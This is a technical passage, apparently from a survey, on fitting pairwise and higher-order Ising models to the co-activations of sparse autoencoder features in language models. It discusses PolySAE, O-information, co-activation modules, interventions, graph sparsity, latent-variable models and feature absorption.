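The next check compares the model's predictions with statistics that the fit does not use directly. For ten neurons, Meshulam and Bialek plot the predicted rate of each joint state against the observed rate. An analyst can do the same for ten features by simulating the fitted model. The three-feature example above would clearly fail this check. In a million independent tokens, the pairwise model predicts that all three features fire together about 39,100 times, but the data would contain about 36,450 such cases, with a standard error of only about 190.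 For a whole dictionary, it is more practical to compare the rates of selected triples and the distribution of the number of active features.

Simulated data can also show whether the sample was large enough. The analyst draws a table of the same size from the fitted model, fits a new model to it and counts how many of the original edges reappear. If many are missing, the sample is too small to support the graph, even if the pairwise model is exactly right. Recovering most of the edges is weaker evidence that the sample is large enough, because the simulated rows are independent and contain no higher-order couplings, which may not be true of the real data.

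Clusters need a comparison with chance because Louvain can find communities even in a random graph. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026), which clusters attention heads by how their activity varies together, uses two comparisons. One rewires the graph at random while keeping each head's number of links, and the other shuffles the known labels among the heads. Both would work for an Ising graph. The paper also sets negative links to zero before clustering, which would be unsuitable for an Ising graph because it would remove the signature of shattering.

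A stricter comparison for features is to reassign each feature's activity in the table to different documents of the same length, independently for every feature. This keeps the feature's firing rate and its persistence within a text but destroys its dependence on other features. A fit to the reassigned table should find almost no couplings, and the number it does find estimates how many false edges persistence alone produces.

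Finally, the analyst can repeat the fit on a second autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues found that the features of different SAEs align only weakly, so individual edges cannot be compared directly. But the SAEs' activations aligned strongly on inputs from a single manifold, so groups from the two fits should trace the same shapes. A group that appears in only one fit may be an artefact of that autoencoder.

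## Other evidence of higher-order dependence in trained networks

The Ising-based groupings of features in the previous section used only pairwise couplings, so they don't show whether trained networks have higher-order couplings. Several studies bear on this question without fitting an Ising model or measuring couplings directly. They look for groups of units that do more together than separately.

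### Products of features in the decoder

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual SAE encoder but lets the decoder also use products of two or three feature values. In one example, the word "Starbucks" activates one feature for stars and another for coffee and tea. An ordinary decoder can only add these two features' directions, while PolySAE's decoder can also use the product of their values to add a third direction that appears only when both are active.

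With z as the vector of feature values, the reconstruction is

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z),

where z ⊗ z lists all products of two values and z ⊗ z ⊗ z all products of three. For GPT-2 Small, with 16,384 features and activations of 768 numbers, Γ alone would have about 3 × 10¹⁵ entries. PolySAE avoids building B and Γ by working in three steps:

1. Multiply z by a matrix U, which compresses the features into 768 numbers.
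2. Square and cube each of the first 64 numbers.
3. Map the 768 numbers, the 64 squares and the 64 cubes back to activation space with three separate matrices.

Squaring a weighted sum of features produces all their pairwise products, and cubing it produces all their triple products. Every pair and triple therefore gets a weight, but all these weights come from just 64 shared patterns. This adds about 690,000 parameters, or 2.7% of the standard SAE's 25 million.

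Koromilas and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE on each of four language models, with and without the products. They tested how well a single feature predicts a label, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was higher with the products in all 12 comparisons. The mean gain was 11.7 points for GPT-2 Small, 9.5 for Pythia-410M, 8.5 for Pythia-1.4B and 3.3 for Gemma-2-2B.

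Reconstruction did not improve in the same way. The error was slightly higher with the products in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three. Since PolySAE can reproduce any standard SAE of the same size, it should have reconstructed better if products explained much of what a linear decoder misses. The products seem to help mainly by changing which features the encoder learns. The comparison also adds pairs and triples at the same time, so it doesn't show whether the triples matter.

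The team also checked whether the decoder simply gives large weights to features that often fire together. In GPT-2 Small, the strength of a pair's product weight had a correlation of only 0.06 with the number of tokens on which both features were active, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary SAE features. Some of this difference is expected, because covariance is calculated from joint activity and decoder weights are not. Still, the low correlation makes it unlikely that the pair weights merely reflect co-occurrence. The test did not cover triples.

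### Why a product in the decoder is not a coupling

A coupling is a term in the log-probability of a joint state, whereas a decoder product is a term in the activation vector for that state. Either can exist without the other. If the coffee and star features fire independently, their coupling is zero, even if the network adds a third direction whenever both are active. Conversely, if each unit in the parity example contributed one fixed direction to the activation, the decoder would need no products, despite the triple coupling of 0.5.

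The choice of dictionary does connect the two, because higher-order couplings among features are partly a property of the autoencoder. An ordinary SAE can represent the third direction with a separate Starbucks feature. If this feature fires with probability 0.9 when the coffee and star features are both active, and 0.001 otherwise, the three features have a triple coupling of about 1.1. A PolySAE that replaces the Starbucks feature with a product would remove this coupling, although the network is the same.

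### Synergy and O-information

Information theory offers measures of joint dependence that don't assume a particular model. Synergy is information that a group of units carries jointly but no smaller part of the group carries. Redundancy is information that several units each carry separately. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, define the O-information to measure the balance between them:

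Ω = [Σᵢ H(sᵢ) − H(s)] − [H(s) − Σᵢ H(sᵢ | all other units)],

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. The first bracket is the total dependence from earlier sections. The second is the part of the joint uncertainty that two or more units share. Ω is negative when synergy dominates and positive when redundancy does.

If two units are independent and balanced and a third is their XOR, each unit has an entropy of 1 bit, all three together have 2 bits, and any two determine the third. The first bracket is then 1 and the second is 2, so Ω = 1 − 2 = −1. For three copies of one balanced unit, the brackets are 2 and 1, so Ω = +1.

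The sign of Ω does not show whether there is a triple coupling, as three examples from earlier sections illustrate.

| Three units | Pairwise couplings | Triple coupling | Ω (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity example | 0 | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| Triangle with very strong negative couplings | strongly negative | 0 | −0.17 |
| Three features that respond to one unrecorded concept | 1.1 | −0.8 | +0.17 |

The parity example and the triangle are almost equally synergistic, but only the parity example has a triple coupling. The three features have a strong triple coupling but are more redundant than synergistic. In *Higher-Order Interactions and their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence Beyond Shannon-Information*, Jansma (2022) relates couplings to information measures. Couplings combine the log-probabilities of individual states, while information measures combine entropies, which average over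 states. Jansma shows that mutual information cannot distinguish all six two-input logic gates, but couplings can when used together with a second set calculated from a different baseline state.

### Synergy among attention heads and experts

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, recorded the size of each attention head's output at every token of 100-token responses. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information is available only from the two heads together at one token and remains available only from the two together at the next. They did the same for pairs of experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model.

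In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of a model's heads or experts lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random or redundant ones. Training only the most synergistic half of the heads with reinforcement learning gave better results than training a random or redundant half, but supervised fine-tuning showed no such difference. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so their position may explain part of these effects.

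Riedl and Rosas pointed out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (October 2026) that these results rest on pairwise calculations. Synergy requires at least three variables, and the third here is the future of the same two heads. The study behind these results does not test whether three heads depend on one another at the same token, which is what a triple coupling would describe. Riedl and Rosas note that a full decomposition is intractable for six or more variables. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also scores heads in pairs, so it has the same limitation.

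Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reports that every triple of heads tested was redundant. This is probably because there were too few samples. The study describes each head by the sequence of positions it attends to most, using 500 examples. If no sequence occurs twice, every estimated entropy equals ln 500, or about 6.215 nats. Every pair then appears to share 6.215 nats of information, and every triple appears redundant, even if the heads are independent. In BERT's first layer, nearly all the reported pairwise values are 6.215.

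*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) applies O-information to neurons during training. It attributes grokking, a sudden shift from memorising to generalising, to synergy among neurons. But pairwise couplings alone can produce such synergy, as the triangle above shows.

### Synergy in large random systems

Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Dark Matter*, ask how common synergy is among all possible distributions. They derive a formula for the average O-information of a random distribution over the 2ⁿ joint states of n binary units. If all distributions are equally likely, the formula gives about −0.05 bits for three units and −1.6 bits for ten, and each further unit lowers the average by about 0.28 bits. Synergy therefore typically dominates in large random systems. By contrast, O-information is never negative in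 models where each variable depends directly on at most one parent.

The team then fitted pairwise Ising models to random distributions of three, six and nine units. The fits reproduced the means and covariances to within 1% on average, but their O-information was too high and their total of redundancy and synergy was too low, which strongly suggests that they had lost synergy. The loss grew with the number of units.

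Adding triple couplings would recover only part of what these fits missed. A distribution over nine units has 511 fields and couplings, of which 466 have order three or more. A third-order fit would still leave out the 382 of order four or more, and in these random distributions those coefficients are typically as large as the lower-order ones.

Activations of trained networks may be very different from random distributions. A random distribution has a complete interaction graph, whereas the recovery methods in earlier sections are useful mainly when most couplings are zero. Liardi and colleagues used only synthetic data, and say it is unknown whether large real systems are as synergistic as random ones. Their result is a good reason to test SAE features for higher-order couplings, but it is not evidence that they have them.

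### Co-activation modules

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, group features by correlation and then test the groups by changing them. They build the groups, or modules, from a single prompt to Gemma 2 2B:

1. In each layer, keep the five strongest SAE features at every token.
2. Join two features in adjacent layers if the correlation between their strengths across the prompt's tokens exceeds 0.9.
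3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large text collection. The connected groups that remain are the modules.

Some modules correspond to a concept, such as China, and others to a relation, such as "capital city". The team switched off the module for a concept or relation in the prompt and amplified the module for an alternative. For example, after they replaced the China module with the Nigeria module, the model answered a question about China's language with "English". The table shows how often these replacements produced the intended answer.

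| Task | Change concept | Change relation | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, using only the most influential feature of each module gave 83%, 83% and 75%. Most modules were fairly specific. Switching off those for country facts left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs, but switching off the verb modules reduced accuracy to 63–73% on all three tasks.

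These tests show that the modules influence the model's answers, but not that their features have higher-order couplings. Two features that fire only on the word "China" will correlate strongly within one prompt. Each layer also passes much of its activation to the next, so a module may contain the same information several times. A whole module could outperform its best feature because the features' separate effects add up. Deng and colleagues also chose or combined some modules by hand, so the success rates are weaker evidence of how well the automatic grouping works.

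### What an intervention adds

A coupling estimated from passive samples describes which states occur together, not what would happen if someone changed one of them. Setting one SAE feature to zero in the code leaves the others unchanged, however strong their couplings. Their causal interaction lies in how they jointly affect later layers. If g is the model's output when an experimenter sets two features, their interaction is

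g(both active) − g(only 1 active) − g(only 2 active) + g(neither active).

The causal interaction between two features has the same formula as a pairwise coupling in 0/1 coding, with the output in place of the log-probability. Strongly coupled features can have no causal interaction, if each adds a fixed amount to the output whether or not the other is active. Features can also be independent and still interact strongly, if the output changes only when both are active.

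*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) extends this idea to larger groups. The method keeps random subsets of the features that are active on an input and measures the model's response to each subset. It then calculates the share of the variation in these responses that all effects of up to r features leave unexplained. For r = 2, this share measures interactions among three or more features. Because the method keeps each feature independently of the others, correlations in ordinary text cannot create a false interaction.

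In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) applied a similar analysis to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They switched off random sets of heads and measured accuracy on history questions. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a larger share of the effect in the last three layers than in the first three.

They also studied interactions among parts of the input, such as words and image patches. When they dropped one member from a strong interaction, the remaining group was also among the strong interactions more than 80% of the time. If couplings behaved the same way, searching for triples only among coupled pairs would miss few triples. However, these results concern the model's output rather than the distribution of its activations.

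The results of switching off several features also need careful interpretation. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) builds on an earlier finding that removing two related features together had less effect than the sum of removing each alone. It tests eight groups of three features in a model of cell biology and reports that redundancy deepens. But the same pattern appears when an output requires both features, because removing either one eliminates the output and removing the other has no further effect. If the features were true backups, removing only one would have little effect, while removing both would have a large one.

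Interventions can also create combinations of features that never occur on real inputs, and the model's response to these may not reflect how it normally works. A large dictionary also has too many triples to test them all. Fitted couplings can help with both problems, since they can be used to choose which groups to test and to check which combinations are plausible. Gradients, which estimate how a small change in a feature affects the output, can also be used to select candidates. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) finds that gradients predict the direction of a single feature's ablation effect far more often than probes do. But a gradient treats each feature's effect separately, so it can miss features that matter only in combination.

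## Is the interaction graph sparse?

Each feature must have few neighbours for fitted couplings to narrow down which groups of features to test. Many recovery guarantees also require this. Sparse autoencoders are sparse in a different sense, and nobody seems to have measured how many neighbours their features have in an Ising graph. Indirect evidence suggests that most features have a few strong neighbours, many share weak couplings through common topics, and some have very many neighbours.

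### Three meanings of "sparse"

Sparse activity means that few features are active on any one input. A sparse graph means that each unit has few neighbours, so the largest degree d is small. "Sparse" can also mean that the total strength of each unit's couplings and field is small, so the width γ is small.

SAE training enforces only sparse activity, which does not imply a sparse graph. A TopK code couples every pair of features even if only 64 of 32,768 are active at once. Conversely, features that fire independently on half of all inputs have no couplings.

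A unit's degree also doesn't determine the total strength of its couplings. A unit with two couplings of 3 has a low degree but a width of at least 6, while 1,000 couplings of 0.002 add up to only 2. The Sparsitron's guarantee requires only a bounded width, but the degree still affects the sample bound through the minimum coupling strength α. If d couplings add up to at most γ, the weakest is at most γ/d, so the factor 1/α⁴ in the bound is at least (d/γ)⁴. For 1,000 neighbours and a width of 2, that is about 6 × 10¹⁰. With fewer samples, an analyst can still recover the strong couplings, but the resulting graph is incomplete.

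### Reasons to expect many neighbours

If 50 mutually exclusive features tile one curved concept, each has 49 neighbours, and the group has 1,225 edges.

It is unclear how many features real SAEs use to represent one concept. In experiments on a circle, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* found that the training loss kept falling until dozens of features represented the circle. In a simulation where adding features to one common manifold kept lowering the loss, an SAE with 100 million features discovered only 3 million distinct ones. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early, and the paper does not establish which case resembles real networks.

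Crowding seems milder in published SAEs. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clusters decoder directions and divides the number of directions in each cluster by the number of dimensions that capture 80% of its variance. The median ratio is 1.67 for Mistral-7B and 2.18 for GPT-2, whereas 50 features on a circle would have a ratio of 25. However, a few very crowded clusters would hardly change the median.

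Shared topics are another reason to expect many neighbours. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) recorded which of about 16,000 SAE features of Gemma 2 2B fired within the same 256-token block. They clustered the features into two groups by co-occurrence. The groups were roughly equal in size, with one active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. Bhalla and colleagues also mention topic as a possible source of indirect correlation. Unless the topic can be inferred from the other units, it acts as a hidden common cause, like unrecorded input to neurons.

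### How a hidden cause couples everything it influences

Let a hidden variable z take the value +1 or −1, and let it act on m units with weight w each:

p(s, z) = (1/Z) exp(wzM), where M = Σᵢ sᵢ.

The units have no couplings to one another. Summing over the two values of z gives p(s) = (2/Z) cosh(wM), so

log p(s) = constant + w²M²/2 − w⁴M⁴/12 + …

M² contains each product of two different units twice, so every pair has a coupling near w². M⁴ contains each product of four different units 24 times, so every group of four has a coupling near −2w⁴. For w = 0.2, these couplings are about 0.04 and −0.0032. There are no triple couplings here, but a field of b on the hidden variable would produce some near −2w³ tanh b sech² b.

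These approximations hold only when mw² is well below 1, because M⁴ also contains pairwise terms, which change each pairwise coupling by −w⁴(m − 4/3). The couplings weaken as the number of units grows, because the other units provide most of the available information about z. For 1,000 units and w = 0.1, each pairwise coupling is about 0.0024 instead of 0.01. Every unit still has 999 neighbours, but its pairwise couplings add up to only about 2.4.

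Real text has more than one topic. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses how several hidden Gaussian variables affect binary votes. The votes come from language models acting as judges, but the same mathematics applies to features. If the influences are weak, r hidden variables produce pairwise couplings that form a matrix of rank at most r, apart from its diagonal. Such a matrix is a sum of r simple patterns, each with one weight per judge or feature, but it usually has no zeros.

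The largest degree stays large even when the common cause is recorded. If one feature fired exactly when the text was code, conditioning on it would remove the couplings that the topic creates among other features, but the code feature itself would have thousands of neighbours. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes candidates for such hubs. In one model's final layer, 21 features that are active on more than 10% of tokens raise or lower the probability of large sets of next tokens with the same first letter.

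### Reasons to expect few neighbours

The main evidence that each feature has few neighbours comes from a 2024 study by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom. They examined SAEs of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 features, and SAEs of Gemma 2 2B. They scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. After they removed weak edges, most features had no links, and the rest formed clusters, many with a recognisable theme. Wider SAEs had smaller clusters.

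Part of this sparsity comes from the method. The original graph had a very large number of weak edges and many high-degree features. Clarke and colleagues raised the cutoff until the largest cluster had at most 200 features, so an isolated feature may still have weak links. The highest-degree features seemed to encode a token's position, so they are also candidates for hubs.

Co-occurrence graphs also leave out links between features that exclude each other. One cluster in GPT-2 Small has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth that fires alongside them when the token has no leading space. The day features link only to the eighth, which gives seven edges. An Ising graph would also link the days to one another, because they exclude each other, for a total of 28 edges. Clarke and colleagues found many pairs that fire together less often than chance, as expected if features exclude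 each other.

A wider dictionary may therefore remove edges between features that fire together but add edges between features that exclude each other. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might have separate features for "red" and "circle", while a large one could have a single feature for "red circle". If a wide SAE splits a general feature into ten specific ones that never fire together, co-occurrence falls, but each new feature has an edge to the other nine.

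Later work suggests that degree depends partly on the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) concludes that no single width yields a complete set of indivisible features. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes features that can be composed from other features during training. This lowers co-occurrence while keeping an average of 64 features active, but raises reconstruction error by 9.3%. Changing the autoencoder can therefore make the co-occurrence graph sparser even when the network stays the same.

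Li and colleagues found evidence of both local structure and shared topics. Features that co-occur tend to have similar decoder directions, far more than chance would explain. Dependence therefore seems to concentrate within regions of the dictionary. But the most clearly described regions each contain thousands of features, so this does not imply that each feature has only a few neighbours.

### Why a sparse fit does not prove a sparse graph

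An ℓ1 penalty removes weak edges whether or not they are real. Suppose a hidden variable acts on 100 units with weight w = 0.1. Every pair then has a correlation of about 0.01 and a coupling of about 0.006, so the graph is complete. Let the penalty strength λ be 4/√n, where n is the number of samples. This is four times the noise in a slope. The table shows roughly how many neighbours pseudolikelihood regression would find for one unit.

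| Samples | λ | Neighbours found, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 40,000 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 160,000 | 0.01 | 38 |
| 640,000 | 0.005 | 97 |

With 40,000 samples the graph looks very sparse, and with 640,000 it looks nearly complete, although the distribution is the same.

Other ways of simplifying a graph have the same limitation. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) keeps only each feature's strong neighbours in its co-occurrence graphs. This makes the graphs easier to read, but the resulting low degrees are not evidence about the features.

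### Tests that could detect sparsity

The plot of degree against sample size, suggested in the table, levels off if the true graph is sparse and its couplings are well above the noise. If the curve keeps rising, the fit is still detecting weaker couplings. With real data, the curve may never level off. It is then more useful to report how many couplings exceed a fixed strength, such as 0.1, once the standard errors are much smaller than that.

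Refitting on fresh documents helps even at a single sample size. In the example, graphs fitted to two independent tables of 40,000 samples would share only about 2% of their edges, because noise largely determines which couplings exceed the penalty. Strong edges would appear in both graphs. A stable graph can still omit thousands of weak edges, so stability is evidence for the edges a fit finds but not for the absence of others.

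To test whether the edges missing from a sparse fit matter, an analyst can compare its held-out predictions with those of a low-rank fit and a dense fit, which penalises squared couplings but keeps all of them. In the example, the other 99 units together explain about 0.5% of the variance in one unit's state, while two neighbours explain only 0.02%. A low-rank model with one weight per unit could capture nearly all of that 0.5%. But a sparse model may predict better on a small dataset only because the dense model has too many parameters to estimate well, so the analyst needs to repeat the comparison at several sample sizes.

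A quicker check is the effective rank of the co-activation matrix, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses to measure how many directions feature co-activations spread over. A low value suggests that a few combinations dominate, as we would expect if hidden causes drove the co-activations. But a few very frequent or strongly active features can also produce a low value, so this check cannot replace fitting a model.

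Planted couplings test whether a method could detect a high degree at all:

1. Choose 200 real features with typical firing rates and assign each a known coupling to a new, artificial unit.
2. For each row of the table, draw the new unit's state from the Ising conditional probability and add it as a column.
3. Run the regression for the new unit and count how many of the 200 neighbours it finds.

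If the regression finds only ten of the new unit's 200 neighbours, low degrees among the real features are not evidence of a sparse graph. Only the new unit's own regression counts in this test, because drawing its state this way also creates weak couplings among those neighbours.

### Measured degrees

The closest published measurement is of causal effects between layers, not couplings. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* traces how 4,065 SAE features in one layer of a cell-biology model affect features in three later layers. The median feature has 284 edges and the mean is 343. Eight features have none, 72 have more than 1,000, and the most connected feature has 2,138.

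These numbers also depend on the procedure. A selective run on 30 features produced a mean of 1,737 edges, but it covered 12 later layers and used ten times as many cells per feature. Causal edges need not match couplings (see the previous section), so an Ising graph may have a different distribution. The distribution does show that features with few active partners on each input can have hundreds of connections overall.

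### Sparse couplings plus hidden variables

If topics create many weak couplings, it is better to model these couplings separately from the direct ones than to penalise them all. The coupling matrix becomes a sum J = S + L, where the sparse matrix S holds the direct couplings and the low-rank matrix L holds the effects of a few hidden variables.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Fused Latent and Graphical Model for Multivariate Binary Data*, fit this model by pseudolikelihood. They designed it for questionnaires, in which a few personality traits influence most answers and details such as wording link some questions directly. One penalty acts on the absolute values in S and another on the sum of the eigenvalues of L. The objective is convex, and their algorithm repeats these steps:

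1. Fit the total matrix J by regression, keeping it close to the current S + L.
2. Reduce every eigenvalue of L by a fixed amount, and set any that become negative to zero.
3. Shrink the couplings in S towards zero, as in an ordinary ℓ1 fit.
4. Adjust for any remaining difference between J and S + L.

Under suitable conditions, the method recovers the graph and the number of hidden variables as the sample grows, but the proof holds only for a fixed number of units.

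The data depend only on the sum S + L, so separating the two parts requires further assumptions. Nussbaum and Giesen explain when the parts can be confused in *Ising Models with Latent Conditional Gaussian Variables* (2019). If S has a hub, its entries concentrate in one row and column, so S can look low-rank. If a hidden variable influences only a few units, L can look sparse. The method therefore works best when direct couplings have no large hubs and each hidden variable acts on many units.

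Nussbaum and Giesen also allow the number of units, p, to grow. Their theorem requires more than a constant times p log p/ξ⁴ samples, where ξ is small when the hidden variables act broadly. If one hidden variable acts equally on all units, ξ is about 2/√p, so the bound grows as p³ log p, compared with log p in the guarantees for sparse graphs. The theorem covers the full likelihood, which is impractical for large tables. Nussbaum and Giesen expect pseudolikelihood to behave similarly, but known guarantees for it are much weaker.

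These models can represent a shared topic in L more easily than a tiled concept. In their main form, both methods allow only positive eigenvalues in L. If a concept is tiled by 50 mutually exclusive features with equal negative couplings, L would need 49 hidden variables to represent them, so the couplings would probably stay in S as 1,225 edges. Nussbaum and Giesen also describe a version that subtracts a second low-rank matrix, which could represent the same couplings with a single pattern.

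A low-rank part does not prove that a hidden cause exists. *Sampling Approximately Low-Rank Ising Models* (2022) rewrites an Ising model with direct couplings as a mixture of distributions in which the units are independent given a hidden continuous variable. Both descriptions give the same probabilities, so an analyst has to check which texts correspond to each hidden factor.

Recording likely common causes is often simpler. *Graphical Model Selection for Gaussian Conditional Random Fields* (Frot, Jostins and McVean, 2015) combines a sparse and a low-rank part with recorded inputs, and fits the model to thousands of variables. Its variables are Gaussian, but a pseudolikelihood regression can also include recorded inputs, such as a text's language, its source and the token's position.

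Recording the cause is especially useful when its influence is strong, because a pairwise low-rank model omits the higher-order couplings that the cause creates. If a hidden ±1 variable acts on four units with w = 0.5, each pair has a coupling of about 0.17, and the four units have a four-way coupling of about −0.05. Adding the variable to the table, or fitting the model separately for each of its values, removes both kinds of coupling.

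## Are the couplings of bounded strength?

The recovery guarantees also need a bounded width γ, the largest total strength of the field and couplings on any one unit. SAE features activate so rarely that γ exceeds 3 in a typical dictionary, and exact relations between features make γ infinite.

### Rare activation

In a model of width γ, every unit is active with probability at least 1/(1 + e^(2γ)). For a feature active on a fraction r of inputs, this means

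γ ≥ ½ ln((1 − r)/r).

Bhalla and colleagues fitted couplings to an autoencoder in which 64 of 32,768 features are active on an average token, so r averages 1/512 and γ is at least 3.1. This bound holds whether a negative field or negative couplings keep a feature inactive. Since the width γ is a maximum over all units, the rarest feature gives the largest lower bound, and one that fires on a single token in a million makes γ at least 6.9. In their higher-order work, Vuffray and colleagues use a slightly milder measure, the largest net influence that any joint state can produce, but the same lower bounds apply to it.

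At γ = 3.1, the factor e^(8γ) in the pairwise bounds is about 7 × 10¹⁰, over 100 times the 500 million tokens on which Bhalla and colleagues trained their autoencoders. At order three, the factor e^(12γ) in the SUPRISE bound is about 2 × 10¹⁶.

These factors say little about how many tokens a fit really needs. Suppose all features are independent and each fires on 1/512 of tokens. The model has no couplings, only fields of −3.1, yet the bound is as large as before. The proof for thresholded pseudolikelihood divides the noise in a slope by the curvature of the objective. For two such features the curvature is about 16r², which is indeed tiny. But the proof takes the noise to be about 1/√n, as it would be for balanced units, when for rare features it is only about 4r/√n. The standard error of the coupling is then

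1/(4r√n),

or about 0.006 for 500 million independent tokens. The number of tokens needed grows as 1/r², whereas e^(8γ) grows as 1/r⁴.

*A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* points out that exponential growth with width is still unavoidable in the worst case. But the hard cases, like the three-unit example in the section on interaction screening, involve strong couplings, not just a strong field.

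### How often features fire together

The number of times features fire together by chance is a simpler guide than the width. The table gives this number for 500 million independent tokens and equally frequent features.

| Frequency of each feature | Smallest γ | e^(8γ) | Joint activations per pair | Joint activations per triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 51 | 2.0 | 6 × 10⁶ | 190,000 | 3,700 |
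| 1 in 512 (average) | 3.1 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 1,900 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 5,120 | 4.3 | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 19 | 0.004 |

This is plenty of data for pairs of average features. The expected number of joint activations is 1,900, with a standard deviation of about 44. A positive or negative coupling of about 0.04 would be detectable even after correcting for testing all 540 million pairs.

As features get rarer, negative couplings are again the first to become hard to detect. When a pair is expected to fire together 19 times, it is still unusual for it never to do so, though if every pair in the dictionary had this expected count, about three would by chance never fire together. If each feature is ten times rarer again, the expected count falls to 0.2, and most pairs never fire together.

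For triples, the difference between positive and negative couplings is severe even at average frequency. About 2% of independent triples, or more than 100 billion, would never fire together in 500 million tokens. An analyst would need about 4.3 billion independent tokens to be confident, after correcting for the number of triples, that a triple's failure to fire together is not due to chance. The same standard requires 6 million tokens for pairs.

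A positive triple coupling needs about 27 joint activations to stand out among all 5.9 trillion triples. The all-active coupling with w = 2 from the section on higher-order couplings would produce roughly that many here. An exhaustive search would miss weaker couplings, though a search over a short list of candidates could use a lower threshold.

Real features that respond to the same concept fire together far more often than independent features would. A triple of such features, the kind that matters most, may therefore have thousands of joint activations, enough to estimate a coupling of either sign. But tokens from the same document are not independent, so the counts fluctuate more than these figures assume.

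### Relations without exceptions

With the other units held fixed, the coupling between two features in a pairwise model is a quarter of the log ratio that Ganmor and colleagues used for neurons:

J = ¼ ln[ P(both) P(neither) / (P(only 1) P(only 2)) ].

When one of these four states never occurs, J is infinite. Three simple relations have this effect:

| Relation | State that never occurs | Coupling |
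|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | either feature alone | +∞ |
| One feature implies another | the specific feature without the general one | +∞ |
| Mutual exclusion | both features together | −∞ |

Features that almost always fire together also have strong couplings. Suppose two features each fire on 1/512 of tokens, and each fires without the other on only 1% of its activations. Their coupling is 3.9, which alone exceeds the minimum width implied by rare activation.

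Decoder directions are a poor guide to which features are duplicates in this sense. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) proves that two features can share a decoder direction but never fire together, or have perpendicular directions but always fire in proportion, even when the SAE reconstructs its input exactly. It also gives an idealised model of feature splitting, in which one SAE has a single feature and another divides that feature's activations among several features with the same direction. At most one of these fires on any input, so features that stand for the same thing exclude one another.

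Like the XOR gates in the background section, these relations also make the order of a coupling ambiguous. With active coded as 1 and inactive as 0, if feature 1 implies feature 2, then x₁x₂ always equals x₁. The triple term x₁x₂x₃ is then the same as the pairwise term x₁x₃, and a search for higher-order couplings cannot tell them apart. If features 1 and 2 exclude each other, x₁x₂ is always zero, so a triple coupling that contains both has no effect to detect.

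### Absorption

Concepts often form hierarchies. For example, every token that reads "short" also starts with S. SAE training often produces a negative coupling between the two corresponding features, although one would expect a positive one.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) first showed this in *A is for Absorption* with four artificial features. Feature 0 was present in 25% of samples and feature 1 in 5%, always together with feature 0. The SAE learned one unit that fired for feature 0 only when feature 1 was absent, and another that fired for feature 1 and reconstructed both directions. With one unit per feature, two units would be active whenever feature 1 was present. The learned solution needs only one, and the training objective rewards that. The coupling would be +∞ between units that each represented one feature, but it is −∞ between the learned units.

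The same thing happened in an SAE of Gemma 2 2B. A feature that seemed to detect words starting with S did not fire on the token "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, its effect on the model's spelling answer disappeared, so it had been carrying the first-letter information. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser SAEs.

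A negative coupling between a general and a specific feature may therefore mean that the concepts always occur together. But absorption has to be nearly complete to reverse the sign. In the artificial example, the general unit fires on 21% of the samples without feature 1, so the coupling turns negative only if the unit fires on less than 21% of the samples with feature 1. For a general feature that fires on 1/512 of other tokens, absorption must exceed 99.8%. At 50% absorption, the coupling would still be +1.6.

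Later designs reduce absorption, but some replace one infinite coupling with another. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) presents an SAE that assigns many features to a parent and sets them to zero whenever the parent is inactive. This SAE matches or improves on earlier ones in the paper's absorption tests, but every feature with a parent implies that parent by construction.

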